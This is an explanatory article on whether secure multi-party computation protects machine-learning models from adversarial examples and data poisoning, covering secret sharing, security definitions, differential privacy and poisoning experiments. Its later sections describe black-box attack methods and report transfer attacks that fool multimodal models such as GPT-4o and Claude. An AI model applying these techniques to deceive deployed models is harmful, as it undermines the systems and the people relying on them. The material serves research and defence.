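# Does secure multi-party computation make machine learning models robust to adversarial examples and poisoning?

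## How secure computation is used in machine learning, and the two attacks in question

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning only the agreed output. The idea dates from the 1980s. In machine learning, the function either trains a model or makes a prediction with a trained one. For example, a hospital can run a scan through a company's diagnostic model without showing the company the scan, and a group of banks can train a fraud detector on records that none of them is allowed to share.

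Adversarial machine learning instead studies deliberate attempts to make a model wrong, either by altering the inputs to a trained model or by corrupting its training data. For a long time the two fields had little to do with each other. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) knew of only a few papers that combined them. More have appeared since. For example, *MPCDIFF* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2024) presents a tool that searches for inputs on which a model under MPC and its ordinary version give different outputs.

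### Computing on shares

Most of the systems discussed here use secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. In additive sharing, the pieces add up to the value modulo a fixed number, so totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. MPC for Transformers, the architecture of current language models, is usually based on additive sharing, according to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025).

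For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs and the public weights 3 and −2. Its score is three times the first input minus twice the second, and it answers "yes" when the score is positive. A client has the private input (1, 1), which gives a score of 1. Shares are whole numbers, so the client first multiplies each entry by 10 and rounds, which gives (10, 10). In real models, this step loses some precision. The client then splits each 10 into two shares modulo 101 and sends one share of each to server A and the other to server B.

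| | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 60 | 51 | 111, which is 10 |
| Second input | 90 | 21 | 111, which is 10 |
| 3 × first − 2 × second | 180 − 180 = 0 | 153 − 42 = 111, which is 10 | 10 |

The servers each apply the weights to their own shares and return the results to the client, without exchanging any messages with each other. The client adds the two results, 0 and 10, and divides by 10 to undo the scaling, which gives the correct score of 1.

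Server A learns nothing about the first input from its share, 60, because the client drew that number at random from 0 to 100. If the input had been −1, which the client would encode as −10, or 91 modulo 101, server A could still hold 60, and server B would then hold 31.

Real systems do this with bigger numbers. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works modulo 2<sup>64</sup>, where arithmetic on a 64-bit processor wraps around anyway. A pharmaceutical company splits the structure of a secret drug candidate between two servers, which compute how strongly the drug binds to a given protein. The protein and the weights are public, as in the small example. In a 2026 competition, the system averaged under 10 milliseconds per prediction with inputs in batches of 64.

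Public weights make the arithmetic easy. If the model owner wants the weights hidden too, the servers must multiply two shared values, $x = x_0 + x_1$ and $y = y_0 + y_1$, and the product contains the terms $x_0y_1$ and $x_1y_0$, for which neither server holds both factors. The standard remedy is a Beaver triple. Before the computation starts, a dealer whom both servers trust picks random numbers $a$ and $b$, works out $c = ab$, and hands out shares of all three. The servers then reveal to each other $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, which look random because $a$ and $b$ are random, and get shares of the product from

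$$xy = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e.$$

Every term on the right is a shared value, a shared value times a public one, or a public number. If $x = 4$, $y = 5$, $a = 7$ and $b = 2$, then $c$ is 14, $d$ is −3 and $e$ is 3, and the sum is 14 − 6 + 21 − 9 = 20. Each multiplication uses up a new triple and needs a round of messages, but all the multiplications in a layer can share one round.

Most of the overhead comes from non-linear functions, which a neural network applies between its layers. The simplest common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To apply it, the servers must compute, in shared form, whether a value is negative, and a single share doesn't reveal that. In the example, server A ends up with 0. The score is positive if server B holds 10 and negative if B holds 91, which stands for −10, so A's share alone doesn't determine the sign.

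One way around this is to convert the shares into shares of single bits and run an adder circuit on them, with the servers exchanging messages at each step of the carry. Another is function secret sharing, in which the dealer prepares keys beforehand that let each server do most of the comparison alone. One prediction by the drug model of Pentyala and colleagues takes about 2.6 million multiply-and-add steps on the secret drug, which the servers do locally, and 12,624 comparisons, which cause all the traffic between them. Each server sends 13.2 megabytes per prediction over 1,549 rounds with the bit method, and about half a megabyte over 37 rounds with function secret sharing.

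The drawback is that each key can be used only once. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) reports 17.1 gigabytes of key material for a single query of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) to BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, requires exponentials and a division, which popular frameworks compute by repeated approximation, according to *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (2026). Designers often go further and replace a function that is slow under MPC with a faster one, so the model that runs under MPC may differ from the one its owner trained.

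### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption, the other common way to do private inference, allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The client encrypts its input and sends it to a server, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and the client decrypts the answer. The server keeps the weights in plaintext. Because there is only one server, nobody has to trust two servers not to collude.

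The homomorphic encryption schemes that suit machine learning offer only addition and multiplication, so the ReLU has to be replaced with a polynomial that approximates it. Each operation also adds noise to the ciphertext, and the server must occasionally reduce the noise in a slow step called bootstrapping before continuing.

The main bottleneck is usually communication for MPC and computation for homomorphic encryption. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) compared the two on the same models and hardware in *Beyond Latency*. For BERT-Tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters, a prediction with homomorphic encryption took 4.0 seconds regardless of the network. MPC with bit conversion took 0.15 seconds on a fast local network and 33 seconds over a slow long-distance link. They estimated the network delays in the MPC times from counted communication rounds and message sizes. Their homomorphic encryption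 time for BERT-Base, 149 seconds, is also an estimate, because the largest layers did not fit in their graphics card's memory.

Many systems use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and MPC for the rest. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 systems published since 2022 and counted 24 built on MPC, 17 on homomorphic encryption and 19 on both. The largest dense model that any of them ran under full cryptographic protection, a size first reached in 2024, has 13 billion parameters, while public models have passed a trillion parameters.

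### Who holds what, and who could cheat

What an MPC protocol promises depends on how badly its designers expect the parties to behave. Semi-honest security, also known as passive security, protects against parties that follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should from the messages they receive. Malicious security, or active security, protects against parties that deviate from the protocol in any way. (The formal definitions compare the protocol with an imaginary trusted party, the ideal functionality.)

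In the small classifier, suppose server B subtracts 20 from its final share before returning it. Server B knows neither the input nor the score, but the client now adds 0 and −10 and reads a score of −1 instead of 1. A protocol with only semi-honest security would not catch this. A maliciously secure protocol adds checks, such as authentication codes on the shared values, so that the honest parties either get the correct output or detect the cheating and stop. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of MPC protocols, lists the high overhead of these checks among the reasons so few real applications use MPC. Of the 62 private inference systems in the audit by Das and colleagues, 55 assume semi-honest parties, 4 allow for malicious ones, and 3 are unclear.

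Both kinds of security also hold only up to a certain number of corrupt parties. If servers A and B collude, they can add 60 to 51 and recover the input.

The word "robust" can cause confusion because cryptographers use it for a protocol that finishes its job even if some parties cheat. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to still predict correctly under the attacks described below.

In **private inference**, a model owner holds trained weights and a client holds an input. They run the protocol between themselves or send shares to servers that run it for them, and the client receives the prediction. Usually both the input and the weights stay hidden, as in 49 of the 62 audited systems, but in the drug-screening system only the input is hidden. A server might try to reconstruct a secret or tamper with the result. The model owner could supply a worse model than the one it advertised.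 The client can submit any input, including one designed to fool the model.

In **secure training**, several data owners each split a dataset into shares for a small group of servers, which run the whole training procedure on the shares. The trained model also exists only as shares. Chaudhari and colleagues describe an attacker by how many data owners and how many servers it can control at the same time. The data owners it controls contribute bad data. In their setting, the owners take no further part in the protocol after handing over their shares. The servers cannot inspect the training records because they hold only shares of them.

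**Secure aggregation** is a much less demanding use of cryptography. It is used in federated learning, where participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data, train a common model locally and send in only their changes to its weights. These updates can still reveal information about the data, so the protocol shows the server only their sum. Suppose two participants have updates of 4 and 7. They agree on a random mask, say 30, which one adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 34 and −23, neither of which is informative on its own, and adds them to get the correct total of 11. The server might try to unmask individual updates or falsify the total, and a participant might send an update designed to damage the model.

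### Adversarial examples and poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. A common illustration is a stop sign with a few stickers on it that a car's camera system classifies as a speed limit sign, although any driver would still recognise it.

In the small classifier, the input (1, 1) scores 1, a "yes". Lowering the first entry by 0.3 and raising the second by 0.3 changes the score to 2.1 − 2.6 = −0.5, a "no". In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and can tell from their signs whether to raise or lower each entry. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, so has to find the right changes by trial and error. Real image classifiers take inputs with thousands of entries, so changes too small to notice in each entry can add up to a large change in the score.

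Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker corrupts part of the training data to change what the trained model does. The crudest aim is to make the model worse overall, as when spammers report thousands of ordinary messages as spam until the filter is useless. A subtler attacker wants to change the model's answers only in a few chosen cases. For example, a bank employee might add invented records to the training data so that a relative's loan application is approved. The attacker may also plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. A face-recognition lock with a backdoor could work normally but open for anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses.

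*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning, and classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks. Targeted and backdoor attacks are hard to notice because they barely change the model's overall accuracy, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out. In federated learning, an attacker can corrupt the model update directly instead of the data, which NIST lists separately as model poisoning.

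Is a model harder to fool with adversarial examples when it runs under MPC, and harder to corrupt with poisoned data when its owners train it under MPC?

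## What the security definition guarantees and what it leaves out

Much of the answer follows from what cryptographers mean by a secure protocol. They compare the protocol with an imaginary computation that is secure by definition, because a list of required properties can always miss one.

### The real world and the ideal world

In the ideal world, the parties send their inputs to a trusted party that nobody can corrupt, called the ideal functionality. It computes the function $f$ and gives each party its output. In the real world there is no trusted party, so the parties run the protocol among themselves. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in the real world than in the ideal one.

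Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on security proofs, describes the ideal world for two parties, one of which the attacker controls:

1. Each party starts with an input.
2. The honest party sends its input to the trusted party. The attacker can send the corrupted party's input, send any other input of the same length, or abort.
3. The trusted party computes $f$ on the inputs it received and gives the corrupted party its output.
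4. The attacker tells the trusted party to continue or to stop. The honest party then receives either its output or a notice that the other party aborted.
5. The honest party outputs what it received. The attacker outputs anything it can compute from what it saw.

Lindell's ideal world lets the attacker take its own output and then stop the honest party from receiving its output, because no two-party protocol can prevent this in general.

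In the real world, the attacker sends all the corrupted party's messages and can deviate from the protocol in any way. The protocol $\pi$ is secure if, for every efficient attacker $A$ against it, there is an efficient attacker $S$ in the ideal world such that, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{IDEAL}_{f,S}(x, y) \approx \text{REAL}_{\pi,A}(x, y).$$

Each side stands for a pair of outputs, the honest party's and the attacker's. The sign ≈ means no efficient test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers call $S$ a simulator because it usually runs $A$ on made-up messages.

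In the small classifier, server A held the shares 60 and 90. A simulator with no access to the client's input can draw two random numbers from 0 to 100, which have exactly the same distribution as real shares. Server A therefore cannot compute anything from its shares that it could not have computed without them.

The comparison also includes the honest party's output. When server B subtracts 20 from its final share, the client reads a score of −1. In the ideal world, a client with the input (1, 1) would get either 1 or an abort notice. The two worlds differ, so the simple protocol is not secure against malicious servers. For semi-honest parties, who also use the inputs they were given, the simulator only has to reproduce the messages a party sees, using that party's input and output.

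Lindell also explains why correctness is hard to define without an ideal world. If a result counted as correct whenever it equals $f$ for some input the cheating party might have used, that input might be infeasible to find, or easy to find only for someone who already knows the honest party's input. In the ideal world, the attacker must send the trusted party an actual input, and the result is correct if it is $f$ of that input. The definition doesn't require the input to be true, typical or harmless.

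### Four properties and two meanings of "robust"

It helps to keep four properties apart when the function is a machine learning model.

| Property | In the small classifier | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of inputs | Neither server can tell (1, 1) from any other input | Any secure protocol, as long as the servers don't collude |
| Correctness of the computation | The client gets three times the first entry minus twice the second, or notices that something went wrong | A maliciously secure protocol (semi-honest security assumes that nobody tampers) |
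| Guaranteed completion | The client gets its score even if server B cheats or stops responding | Only protocols with guaranteed output delivery |
| Adversarial robustness | Inputs close to (1, 1) also get a "yes" | The weights |

If an attacker can move each entry of the input (1, 1) by up to $r$, the classifier's score can fall by at most $3r + 2r = 5r$. The score starts at 1, so the answer stays "yes" as long as $r$ is below 0.2. This calculation of adversarial robustness is the same whether the model runs under MPC or on an ordinary computer.

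In cryptography, a "robust" protocol is guaranteed to finish even if some parties cheat. Many popular protocols offer only security with abort, in which the honest parties stop when they detect cheating. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*, by Wang, Dani and colleagues, uses "robust" in the cryptographic sense. The paper is about private inference, not adversarial examples.

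In their protocol, each server also holds the other servers' shares in encrypted form. If one server accuses another of cheating, a semi-honest third party checks the accusation against a commitment, a sealed record of what the accused server should hold. If the accusation is correct, the third party publishes the key to the cheater's share, and the other servers recover the share and continue the computation. With $n$ servers, this works for up to $n - 2$ cheaters, because if the third party opened the shares of $n - 1$ cheaters, the last server could combine them with its own and read the client's input.

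If a client of this protocol submits an adversarial example, it reliably receives the model's wrong answer, even when some of the servers cheat.

### Why a secure protocol reproduces the model's mistakes

The main argument against expecting adversarial robustness from MPC has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A secure protocol for $f$ gives the same results as a trusted party that computes $f$.
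2. A party can send the trusted party any input.
3. An adversarial example is an input on which $f$ gives the wrong answer.
4. Therefore, if a party submits an adversarial example, a secure protocol returns the same wrong answer.

The altered input, (0.7, 1.3), scores −0.5 on an ordinary computer. Under MPC, the client encodes it as (7, 13), and server A might get the same shares as before, 60 and 90. Server B then gets 48 and 24, because 60 + 48 = 108 and 90 + 24 = 114, which are 7 and 13 modulo 101. Server A computes 180 − 180 = 0 and server B computes 144 − 48 = 96. The sum, 96, represents −5, so the client gets −0.5, the same "no" as on an ordinary computer.

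A protocol that answered "yes" here would be insecure by definition, because a trusted party computing $f$ would have answered "no".

This can happen even when the client is honest. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign takes no part in the protocol, and the car that photographs the sign submits exactly what its camera recorded. No party is corrupt, so even a protocol with the strongest kind of security has nothing to detect.

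The parties can restrict which inputs they accept. For example, they could require each image to carry the camera's digital signature and check the signature under MPC. This would catch images that a client edited after they were taken, but a photo of a sign with stickers on it would still have a valid signature. Adding the check also changes the function $f$ that the parties compute.

The argument also applies to training, where the function $f$ is the training algorithm and each party's input is a dataset. Suppose several banks train a simple fraud detector that flags every transfer above the midpoint between the average legitimate transfer and the average fraudulent one. The legitimate transfers in their records are \$100, \$200 and \$300, and the fraudulent ones are \$900, \$1,000 and \$1,100. The averages are \$200 and \$1,000, so the detector flags transfers above \$600.

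Now an employee at one bank adds three invented transfers of \$1,000 and labels them legitimate. The average legitimate transfer rises to \$600 and the cut-off to \$800, so a fraudulent transfer of \$700 gets through. If the banks compute the averages under a secure protocol, they still get a cut-off of \$800, because a trusted party would have computed the same value from those records.

In *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019) tested poisoning in a setting close to the ideal world. They assumed a central server that runs the agreed training code faithfully and leaks nothing, as a trusted party would. The attacker could alter only its own data. They split each of three datasets among ten parties, and the attacker tried to teach the model a false link between an attribute and a label.

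In a dataset of newsgroup posts, the attacker linked the word "computer" to the topic of baseball. When trained on clean data, the model assigned none of the posts containing the word to baseball. When the attacker contaminated 5% of the training records, which is half of one party's data, the model assigned 37% of those posts to baseball. In a dataset of credit card customers, the share of single men who the model predicted would default rose from 11% to 23%. Both results are averages over 50 runs.

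The server in this setup releases the joint model to a party only if it is more accurate than a model trained on that party's data alone. The contaminated models still passed this test, because pooling the data improved overall accuracy by more than the contamination reduced it. In 2022, Chaudhari and colleagues also poisoned models trained under actual MPC protocols.

The argument assumes that the attacker already has a working adversarial example or poisoned dataset, and that the protocol computes exactly the original $f$. This leaves four ways in which MPC could still affect robustness:

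- The attacker may know less. If MPC hides the weights from clients, they may find it harder to work out which changes to an input will fool the model.
- The protocol may compute a different function. Rounding and simplified activation functions change the model slightly, so it may make its mistakes on different inputs.
- The attacker may be a server. A company that runs an ordinary model on one server can change its predictions at will, whereas a maliciously secure protocol prevents this as long as enough of the servers are honest.
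- The parties may choose a more robust function. For example, they could agree on a training algorithm that discards suspicious records, and run all of it under MPC.

### Adding poisoning to the definition

Chaudhari and colleagues pointed out that the usual security definition for secure training doesn't account for data owners with poisoned data. They extended it to cover their attacker, which can control data owners and servers at the same time. Under their definition, a training protocol is secure if it meets two conditions:

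1. It does as well as a trusted party that receives a dataset from each owner, runs the training algorithm $f$ on all of them, and gives the servers shares of the result.
2. The trained model is robust to poisoning, meaning that it classifies new samples correctly with high probability.

The condition about the trusted party essentially restates the standard definition. The trusted party doesn't inspect or correct the datasets, so a protocol can meet this condition even if its training algorithm is very easy to poison. The condition about robustness depends only on $f$ and the data, and a researcher can test it on an ordinary computer without any cryptography. The definition has to include it separately because it doesn't follow from the rest.

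A secure protocol can help against poisoning in one way. An attacker that controls some data owners and some servers might want to read the honest owners' data on those servers and use it to design its poison. If the protocol is secure, the attacker learns nothing from its servers that would help.

"With high probability" doesn't specify how much poisoning a model should withstand. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses a more exact definition that also covers adversarial examples. It treats training and prediction as a single function of the training set and the test input. Four numbers limit the attacker: how many training records it can alter, how far it can move each one's features, how far it can move the labels, and how far it can move the test input. A prediction is robust if no combination of changes within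 these limits alters it.

For example, if the attacker can't change the training data, the small classifier's "yes" at (1, 1) is robust to changes of less than 0.2 to each entry of the test input. The definition only requires the prediction to stay the same, so a wrong prediction can be robust too.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

People often combine differential privacy with MPC. MPC hides the inputs while the parties compute $f$, but allows $f$ to be any function. Differential privacy restricts $f$ by requiring that changing one record in the data has little effect on the probability of any outcome.

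More exactly, a randomised training algorithm $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S].$$

Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training or to the finished model. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise.

A poisoning attacker also changes records, so the same property limits what the attacker can achieve. Suppose it changes $k$ records of a clean dataset $D_0$, one at a time, which gives the datasets $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_k$. Each differs from the one before in a single record, so each step multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and

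$$P[M(D_k) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D_{k-1}) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P[M(D_0) \in S].$$

Let $S$ be the set of models that approve a certain loan application, and suppose that training on clean data produces such a model 1% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and a bank employee changes 4 records, the probability can rise by a factor of at most $e^2$, to about 7.4%. The limit is about 90% with 9 records and above 100% with 10, so with 10 it no longer restricts the probability.

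Many practical algorithms satisfy only a weaker version of the definition, which adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side. After $k$ changes, the extra term grows to $\delta(e^{k\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$, which is about $10\delta$ in the example with 4 records.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proposed differential privacy as a general defence. It defines the attacker's loss as a measure of how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants. If this loss can't be negative, changing $k$ records can reduce its expected value by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. To cut the expected loss to a tenth, the attacker must therefore change at least $\ln(10)/\varepsilon$ records, which means 5 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and 24 if it is 0.1. The attacker can never reduce a positive expected loss to zero, although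 this might be possible under the weaker definition with $\delta$.

They also tried to break the defence with an attacker who knew the whole training set and the algorithm, but not the random noise. The attacker used gradient descent to find damaging changes to the records. The attacks worked when the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. The protection may be stronger than the bound implies, or better attacks may exist.

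This protection covers only the training data. Ma and colleagues mention earlier defences that used differential privacy against adversarial examples, but those require randomness in prediction as well as in training.

#### How much it helps in practice

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, were more sceptical. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. For each of 100 test images, they replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of that image and measured how badly the model did on it. On their scale, 0 means that a defence brings the error back to that of an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 means that it does no better than an ordinary model trained on the poisoned data.

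The differentially private models scored far above 1. The median was 9.2 when $\varepsilon$ was 2 and 27.3 when it was 0.5, so more privacy made the result worse. Overall accuracy also fell, to 97.2% and 91.4% respectively.

The scale makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. It counts all the private model's errors, including those the noise would have caused without any poisoning. It also divides by the harm that poisoning does to an ordinary model, which was probably small for many images, since five records are a tiny part of the training set. The scores therefore show that someone who cared about a targeted image would usually have been better off with the ordinary model, even a poisoned one, but they don't show that poisoning affected the private models more. The images that were easiest to attack were also the ones that the noise most often caused the private models to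 get wrong.

Oprea and Jagielski explain that this is compatible with the results of Ma and colleagues, who compared private models trained on clean data with private models trained on poisoned data and found little difference. Ma and colleagues didn't compare either kind with ordinary models.

Oprea and Jagielski had better results with gradient clipping. The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to cap how much each record can influence a training step, then add noise. They kept the cap and left out the noise, which gives no differential privacy. At the best setting, the median score was 0.24, the model beat ordinary training in 60% of cases, and accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. When the cap was too tight, the median score was 5.67. They suggest that clipping, rather than differential privacy itself, explains much of the success others reported against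 poisoning. However, they tested only one simple attack, which was not designed to get around the cap.

Later work has mostly improved the guarantees. Among the examples Rose and Oprea list, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the bound of Ma and colleagues to individual predictions, and Saxena and colleagues (2026) made it easier to analyse training procedures with many noisy steps.

#### Data owners with many records

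In secure training, a dishonest data owner can usually change far more than a handful of records. In Hayes and Ohrimenko's experiments, contaminating 5% of the credit card data meant changing 1,000 records. Keeping the factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ at 7.4 for 1,000 changed records would require $\varepsilon = 0.002$, and Oprea and Jagielski's classifier already lost a good deal of accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

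An alternative is to count each owner's whole dataset as one record, so that no single owner can have much effect on the model. Hayes and Ohrimenko note that this has worked with hundreds or thousands of participants who each hold a small part of the data. It suits ten hospitals much less well, because a model that barely depends on any one hospital's data can't learn much from all ten.

Who adds the noise also matters. In local differential privacy, each participant randomises its own data before sending it, so nobody needs to trust a central party. According to *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025), a small proportion of malicious participants can manipulate the results.

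For example, suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each gives the true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. To estimate the true share of "yes" answers, the analyst subtracts 25 percentage points from the reported share and doubles the result. Without this randomisation, one person could shift the result by 1 percentage point by lying. With it, a person who ignores the randomisation and picks an answer can shift the estimate by 2 points, because the correction doubles the effect of every report. Stronger privacy requires a larger correction, so each false report has a greater effect.

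A related approach, shuffle differential privacy, mixes the participants' messages so that nobody can tell who sent which. Each person can therefore add less noise. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) reports that malicious participants can harm the accuracy of the results and the privacy of the others, and proposes a general defence for a broad class of queries.

MPC can prevent participants from skipping or faking their noise. Participants secret-share their data, and the servers generate and add the noise as part of $f$. If the protocol is maliciously secure, a dishonest server can't leave the noise out either. A participant can still submit false data, but the $e^{k\varepsilon}$ limit then applies to its effect, and the data doesn't get the extra weight that false reports have under local differential privacy.

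## Whether hidden weights make adversarial examples harder to find

MPC can hide a model's weights from the people who send it inputs, and the most efficient attacks need those weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the simplest of these white-box attacks, the fast gradient sign method, in 2015. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, with respect to every entry of the input $x$. The signs of the gradient show which way to move each entry, and the attacker moves them all by the same small amount $\varepsilon$:

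$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this change turned the small classifier's "yes" at (1, 1) into a "no" at (0.7, 1.3). The attack takes one calculation and no queries.

A client that doesn't know the weights can't do this calculation, so an attacker has to search for changes that it could otherwise have computed. This is the best argument that MPC makes a model harder to fool. A typical photo classifier takes about 150,000 numbers as input, so the attacker can't try every combination of signs.

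However, hiding the weights doesn't change which inputs are adversarial examples. The smallest equal change to both entries that turns the "yes" at (1, 1) into a "no" is still about 0.2. How much hiding the weights helps therefore depends on how well attacks work without them. These attacks fall into three main kinds.

### Examples made on a substitute model

Models trained on similar data for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. An attacker can therefore use a transfer attack, which means training or downloading a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it, and submitting the result to the hidden model. Suppose the attacker trains its own version of the small classifier and gets weights of 2.5 and −1.5. These have the same signs as the hidden weights, so the white-box attack again changes (1, 1) to (0.7, 1.3). This input scores −0.2 on the substitute and −0.5 on the hidden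 model, so both misclassify it.

About a decade ago, Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker can even train the substitute using only the labels that the hidden model returns. More than 84% of the adversarial examples they made this way also fooled the hidden model, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025).

Adversarial examples transfer best between similar models. Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (*On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, 2022) made adversarial examples on ResNet18, a convolutional network, changing each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. With the strongest of their four attacks, 97% of the examples also worked on ResNet50, a larger network in the same family. The rate was 54% on VGG16, an older convolutional design, and 32% on a vision transformer, which has a very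 different architecture.

Many models that researchers run under MPC, such as BERT-Base, are public. If a company fine-tunes a public model and hides only the fine-tuned weights, the original is probably a good substitute for an attacker to use when searching for adversarial examples.

Transfer attacks also work on large commercial models that accept images, although the reported success rates vary widely. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photos so that five public models would represent each one much as they represent a chosen target picture. They changed no colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and didn't query the commercial models while making the changes. An attack counted as successful if the commercial model's description of the altered photo closely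 matched its description of the target picture. The success rate was 54% on GPT-4o, 31% on Claude 4.7 and 18% on GPT-5.4.

These rates depend heavily on how close the match has to be. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports a success rate of over 90% on several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o. When Wang and colleagues tested the same method with their stricter threshold, its success rate on GPT-4o was 22%.

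An attacker who will accept any wrong description has an easier task. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), examples made on a single open model succeeded about 67% of the time on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. *JECA^2* (2026) reports success rates of only 12% to 18% on closed models judging whether an image was fake, compared with 2.7% for random noise. It describes transfer to such services as limited.

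### Searches guided by scores

If the service returns scores, the attacker can measure the effect of each change to the input. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the attacker's goal using a margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attacker tries to push the margin below zero within a fixed number of queries.

For example, an attacker who doesn't know the small classifier's weights could query (1.1, 0.9), which scores 1.5, and (0.9, 1.1), which scores 0.5. The second score is lower by 1, so the attacker learns that lowering the first entry and raising the second reduces the score. Changing each entry of (1, 1) by 0.3 in this way gives the same adversarial example as the white-box attack.

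With thousands of entries, the attacker tries $q$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_q$ and combines the results into an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(x+\eta u_k) - S(x-\eta u_k)\big]\,u_k.$$

Here $S$ is the score that the attacker wants to change and $\eta$ is a small step. Each direction takes two queries. Other attacks change a random patch or pattern in the image and keep the change if it helps, without estimating the gradient.

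The gradient estimate can be rough. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that attacks succeed more than 70% of the time if they get the signs right for the 20% to 30% of entries with the largest gradients.

*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) tested such searches on small image classifiers with the rounding and polynomial activation functions homomorphic encryption requires. With about 100 queries per image, two existing attacks changed the answer for 78% and 86% of the images, and an attack designed for private inference reached 94%.

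An attack that uses the model's scores can also be more effective than a transfer attack. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on eleven image classifiers. The best transfer attack reduced average accuracy to 17.7%, and a score-based search with up to 720 queries per image reduced it to 12.1%. The search redraws parts of the image instead of keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

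### Searches guided by labels alone

When the service returns only a label, small changes to the input usually have no visible effect, because the label changes only at the boundary between two classes. The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018), one of the earliest methods for such services, starts with an image that the model already gets wrong and takes random steps along the boundary towards the original image. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as very inefficient because it makes almost no use of the answers to earlier queries.

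Many newer attacks look for the direction in which the boundary is closest. If $F$ gives the model's label and $y$ is the correct one, the distance to the boundary in direction $d$ is

$$g(d) = \min\{r > 0 : F(x + r\,d) \neq y\}.$$

The attacker can find this distance by repeatedly halving an interval. In the small classifier, let $d$ be (−1, 1), which lowers the first entry and raises the second. Starting from (1, 1), the attacker gets a "no" at distances 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a "yes" at 0.125 and 0.1875. A sixth query, at about 0.219, gives another "no", so the boundary is between 0.1875 and 0.219, and its exact distance is 0.2. If the attacker lowers both entries instead, the boundary is at distance 1, so the direction (−1, 1) is much better.

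An attacker can use a single query to test whether a new direction reaches the decision boundary sooner than the best one so far, by moving the current best distance in the new direction and checking whether the label has changed. RayS, an attack from 2020, flips the signs of whole blocks of entries in the direction vector and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. Liu and colleagues improved on RayS with DPAttack, which starts from a pattern based on the frequencies in the image and keeps neighbouring entries with the same sign together.

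They tested it on ResNet-50 with 200 photos, changing each colour value by at most 5% of its range. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded within a given number of queries.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump (2020) | RayS (2020) | DPAttack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 97.5% | 100% |

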